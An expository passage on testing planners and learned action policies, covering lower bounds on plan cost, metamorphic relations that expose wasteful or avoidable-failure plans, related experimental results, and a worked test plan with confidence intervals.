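Their formula for Miconic, the domain in which a lift carries passengers, is 2W + R + F. W is the number of passengers still waiting, R the number on board, and F the number of other floors where the lift must stop. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger is waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 5, and another is already on board, also for floor 5. The lower bound is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 actions. The obvious plan has two moves, one boarding and two exits, which is also five actions, so it is optimal.

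A search with these formulas found optimal plans for 348 of 1,170 test problems, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading classical planner. The formulas also give a lower bound for many problems that the search couldn't finish. They rely on assumptions that PDDL doesn't enforce, such as no block having two others directly on top of it, so a program has to check those assumptions first. One check found an error in a public competition problem, where a robot stood on a tile marked as free.

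Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still clearly outperform language models when a plan must be optimal. A classical planner is therefore a sensible source of lower bounds and comparison plans, even for testing a language model that solves more problems than the planner does.

A large gap between a plan and its lower bound doesn't prove that the plan is wasteful. If the bound is three actions and the plan has six, the best plan could have anywhere from three to six. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) shows that lower bounds don't help prove that a plan is wasteful, because the proof always requires finding a better plan.

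### Comparing a planner with itself

Comparing a planner's own plans for related problems can reveal mistakes with less work than obtaining reference plans. This idea comes from software testing, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the oracle problem as arising when the correct output is unknown, ambiguous or takes too much work to obtain. Metamorphic testing works around this problem with metamorphic relations, rules that link a program's correct outputs on related inputs. For example, if every road is two-way, the shortest distance from X to Y must equal the shortest distance from Y to X. A route finder that gives 12 km one way and 15 km the other has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the true distance.

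For planning, let h*(s) be the best cost from state s, and suppose an action of cost c leads from s to s′. Putting this action in front of a best plan from s′ gives a valid plan from s, with a total cost of c + h*(s′). The best plan from s can't cost more, so

h*(s) ≤ c + h*(s′).

Let C(s) be the cost of the plan that the planner returns from s. Any valid plan from s′ costs at least h*(s′), so if C(s) is greater than c + C(s′), the plan from s costs at least C(s) − c − C(s′) more than an optimal plan.

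Suppose the planner returns eight actions for the four blocks. A tester then picks up A and asks for a plan from there, and the planner returns a three-action plan: stack A on B, pick up C, stack C on D. Together with picking up A, that makes four actions, so the eight-action plan is at least four actions longer than necessary. The tester can prove this with only the two plans and a check that both are valid.

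Putting A down again leads back to the start, so the relation also holds in reverse. Suppose another planner returns a four-action plan from the start but a six-action plan after the tester picks up A. The six-action plan is longer than necessary, because putting A down and then following the four-action plan takes only five actions.

A plan is also proven wasteful if there is a better route from any state along it, since the agent could follow the plan to that state and then switch. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) looked for better routes by running earlier versions of a policy, saved during its training. Training produces these versions anyway, and even a worse policy may take a better route from some states. Combined with older tests, the method proved that the final policy's plans were wasteful from 77.4% of the Blocksworld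 states that policy could solve. Across ten domains, the share ranged from 17.6% to 79.8%.

The states being compared can be more than one action apart. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) compute from a problem's rules how much harder one state can be than another. If state t is at most two actions harder than s, and the planner has a five-action plan from s, any plan from t longer than seven actions is wasteful. Together with a search for shorter plans, this method found faults in 5.0% to 84.1% of states, depending on the domain. The planners had solved every problem from its original starting state, so testing only from there would have missed all the failures from other states. Eisenhut and colleagues also prove that every fault their method reports is real.

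### Making the problem easier

When a planner fails outright, it may be unclear whether success was possible. In a driving game, for example, the surrounding traffic can make a crash unavoidable. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) identifies avoidable failures by comparing a problem with an easier version. If the driving policy gets through heavy traffic but crashes after the tester removes a car ahead, the crash was avoidable, because the decisions that worked in the heavier traffic would also have worked without that car. If the policy crashes in both versions, the comparison doesn't show whether either crash was avoidable.

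In the four-block problem, dropping "C on D" from the goal makes the problem easier, because any plan that achieves both goal facts also achieves "A on B". A planner therefore has a fault if it solves the full problem but fails on the easier one, or if it solves the full problem in four actions but takes six for "A on B" alone.

When the environment is random, the comparison uses the probability of failure. The argument is a chain of inequalities:

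best possible on easy ≤ best possible on hard ≤ policy on hard < policy on easy.

The last inequality is what the tester observes. It follows that the policy fails more often on the easy version than it has to.

Eniser and colleagues tested policies for three games. In a highway game small enough to calculate the number of avoidable failures exactly, with random events held fixed, their method found an average of 71.2 out of 79.8. In a spacecraft-landing game, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a fault would have been badly misleading.

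The proof rules out false alarms only if the failure probabilities are exact. Eniser and colleagues estimated them from 50 runs each and compared a state with up to 500 harder ones, so chance alone could produce a false alarm. Suppose 10% of runs fail unavoidably in the easy state and in every harder one, and the easy state fails in five of its 50 runs. Each harder state has a 43% chance of failing four times or fewer, which would trigger a false alarm because it appears to fail less often than the easy state. After ten comparisons, at least one false alarm is almost certain. Repeating any suspicious pair with new runs would remove most false alarms.

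Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, built a general testing tool for policies and applied the same method to Cart Pole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The easier version started with the pole closer to vertical. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy succeeded from the larger angle but failed from the smaller one. They do not report how many pairs they tested or how many false alarms they found, so the result shows that the policy has faults but not how common they are.

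A smaller angle isn't always easier, either. If the pole leans left and is swinging right, starting it upright with the same swing puts it further along in its fall to the right. A failure from there is a fault in the planner only if some sequence of moves could still have saved the pole.

### Wasteful routes through a house

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four neural-network planners for wasted steps. The planners controlled a simulated household robot that had to find objects in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. In one case, the robot took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when it had to head for a different object first.

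They tested four kinds of change, none of which should shorten the best route. Each kind had 200 original tasks and 200 changed ones. The table shows how often the robot needed fewer steps after the change, averaged over the planners.

| Change | Fewer steps |
|---|---|
| head for another object first | 33.6% |
| replace one action halfway through | 20.3% |
| narrow the camera's field of view | 36.9% |
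| change the lighting or materials | 37.0% |

The overall average was 31.9%. A simpler test for robots that kept returning to the same place detected waste in only 5.1% of cases.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the simulator and a real home could cause false alarms, but they didn't measure how many. Within the simulator, most of the alarms are probably correct in the narrow sense that a shorter route existed. New lighting doesn't move walls, so the shorter route should also work in the original home, and a program could confirm this by replaying the route there.

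But a longer route doesn't necessarily mean the robot chose badly. The robot doesn't know where the toilet is. If the toilet is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a sensible robot will guess wrong half the time, and a forced detour may lead it the right way. The lighting result has a similar weakness. If new lighting changed the robot's choices at random, nearly half of the changed runs would be shorter and about as many would be longer. That would still be a fault, since lighting shouldn't affect the route so much, but a different one from poor route planning. Reporting how many runs became longer would help distinguish the two faults.

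### Agents that follow written instructions

For language-model agents, a natural relation is that two wordings of the same task should produce the same result. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares final states, such as the meetings in a calendar, and ignores differences in the agent's steps or reply. As with an executable check, it is best to compare only the facts that matter for the task, so that different final states count as equal if they meet the goal.

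An alarm may also be false because the two wordings accidentally differ in meaning. *LGMT* (2026), a metamorphic test of logical reasoning in language models, audited a sample of its alarms, and the results suggested that few were false. A similar audit is worth doing whenever a language model writes the alternative wordings.

### What a pass proves

Gross and colleagues point out that metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A planner can still pass if its errors are consistent with one another. Suppose it returns eight actions for the four blocks and seven after the tester picks up A. The plans pass the test because 8 ≤ 1 + 7, although both are four actions too long.

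This fault shows up near the goal. When only "stack C on D" remains, a planner that always adds four actions returns a plan of five. Once C is on D, the goal is met, so the relation allows the earlier plan only one action. Testing late states as well as early ones is therefore worthwhile.

Testing every action in every state would prove that all the plans are optimal. If C(s) ≤ c + C(s′) always holds and the planner returns an empty plan in goal states, C meets the same two conditions as Pereira and colleagues' formulas, so it is a lower bound on the best cost. C is also the cost of a valid plan, so it must equal the best cost. This test is feasible with four blocks, which have only 125 states, including those in which the hand holds a block. Ten blocks have about 105 million states, so in practice a tester can only try a sample, and a sample without violations may have missed the faulty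 states.

Consistency is even weaker evidence when the goal is stated only in words. A planner that always takes "A on B" to mean that B goes on A can give consistent plans for every version of the task. Majority-vote rewards have the same weakness.

### A test plan

For a planner that is ready for use, a reasonable order is:

1. Before training, set aside about 400 problems of the kind the planner will face. Include held-out domains and renamed copies if the job requires them, but report those results separately.
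2. Run the planner once on each problem, check every plan, and calculate the success rate with a confidence interval.
3. Compute a lower bound for each problem with a valid plan. Look for cheaper plans with a solver or with saved versions of the policy.
4. Carry out the first action of each valid plan and have the planner plan again from there. Repeat this halfway through and just before the goal, then try an easier version of the problem.
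5. Confirm the alarms by replaying the cheaper plan on the original problem. If the environment is random, use new runs.
6. If the goals exist only in words, have people judge a sample of the plans, including some that raised no alarm.

Suppose that 340 of the 400 plans are valid, a success rate p of 0.85. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.85 ± 1.96 · √(0.85 · 0.15/400) = 0.85 ± 0.035,

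or 81.5% to 88.5%. With 400 problems the margin is never more than about five percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many problems. The formula fails at the extremes. If all 400 plans were valid it would give a margin of zero, although the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%.

The interval also assumes that the problems are independent. States from the same run tend to share faults, so 20 states from each of 20 runs don't count as 400 independent problems.

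Plan quality needs a separate figure. Suppose 120 of the 340 valid plans match their lower bounds, and the tester finds a better plan for another 90. The remaining 130 are undecided, so between 120 and 250 of the plans are optimal, or 35% to 74%. Testing more problems won't narrow this range much, but tighter lower bounds or a longer search for better plans can.
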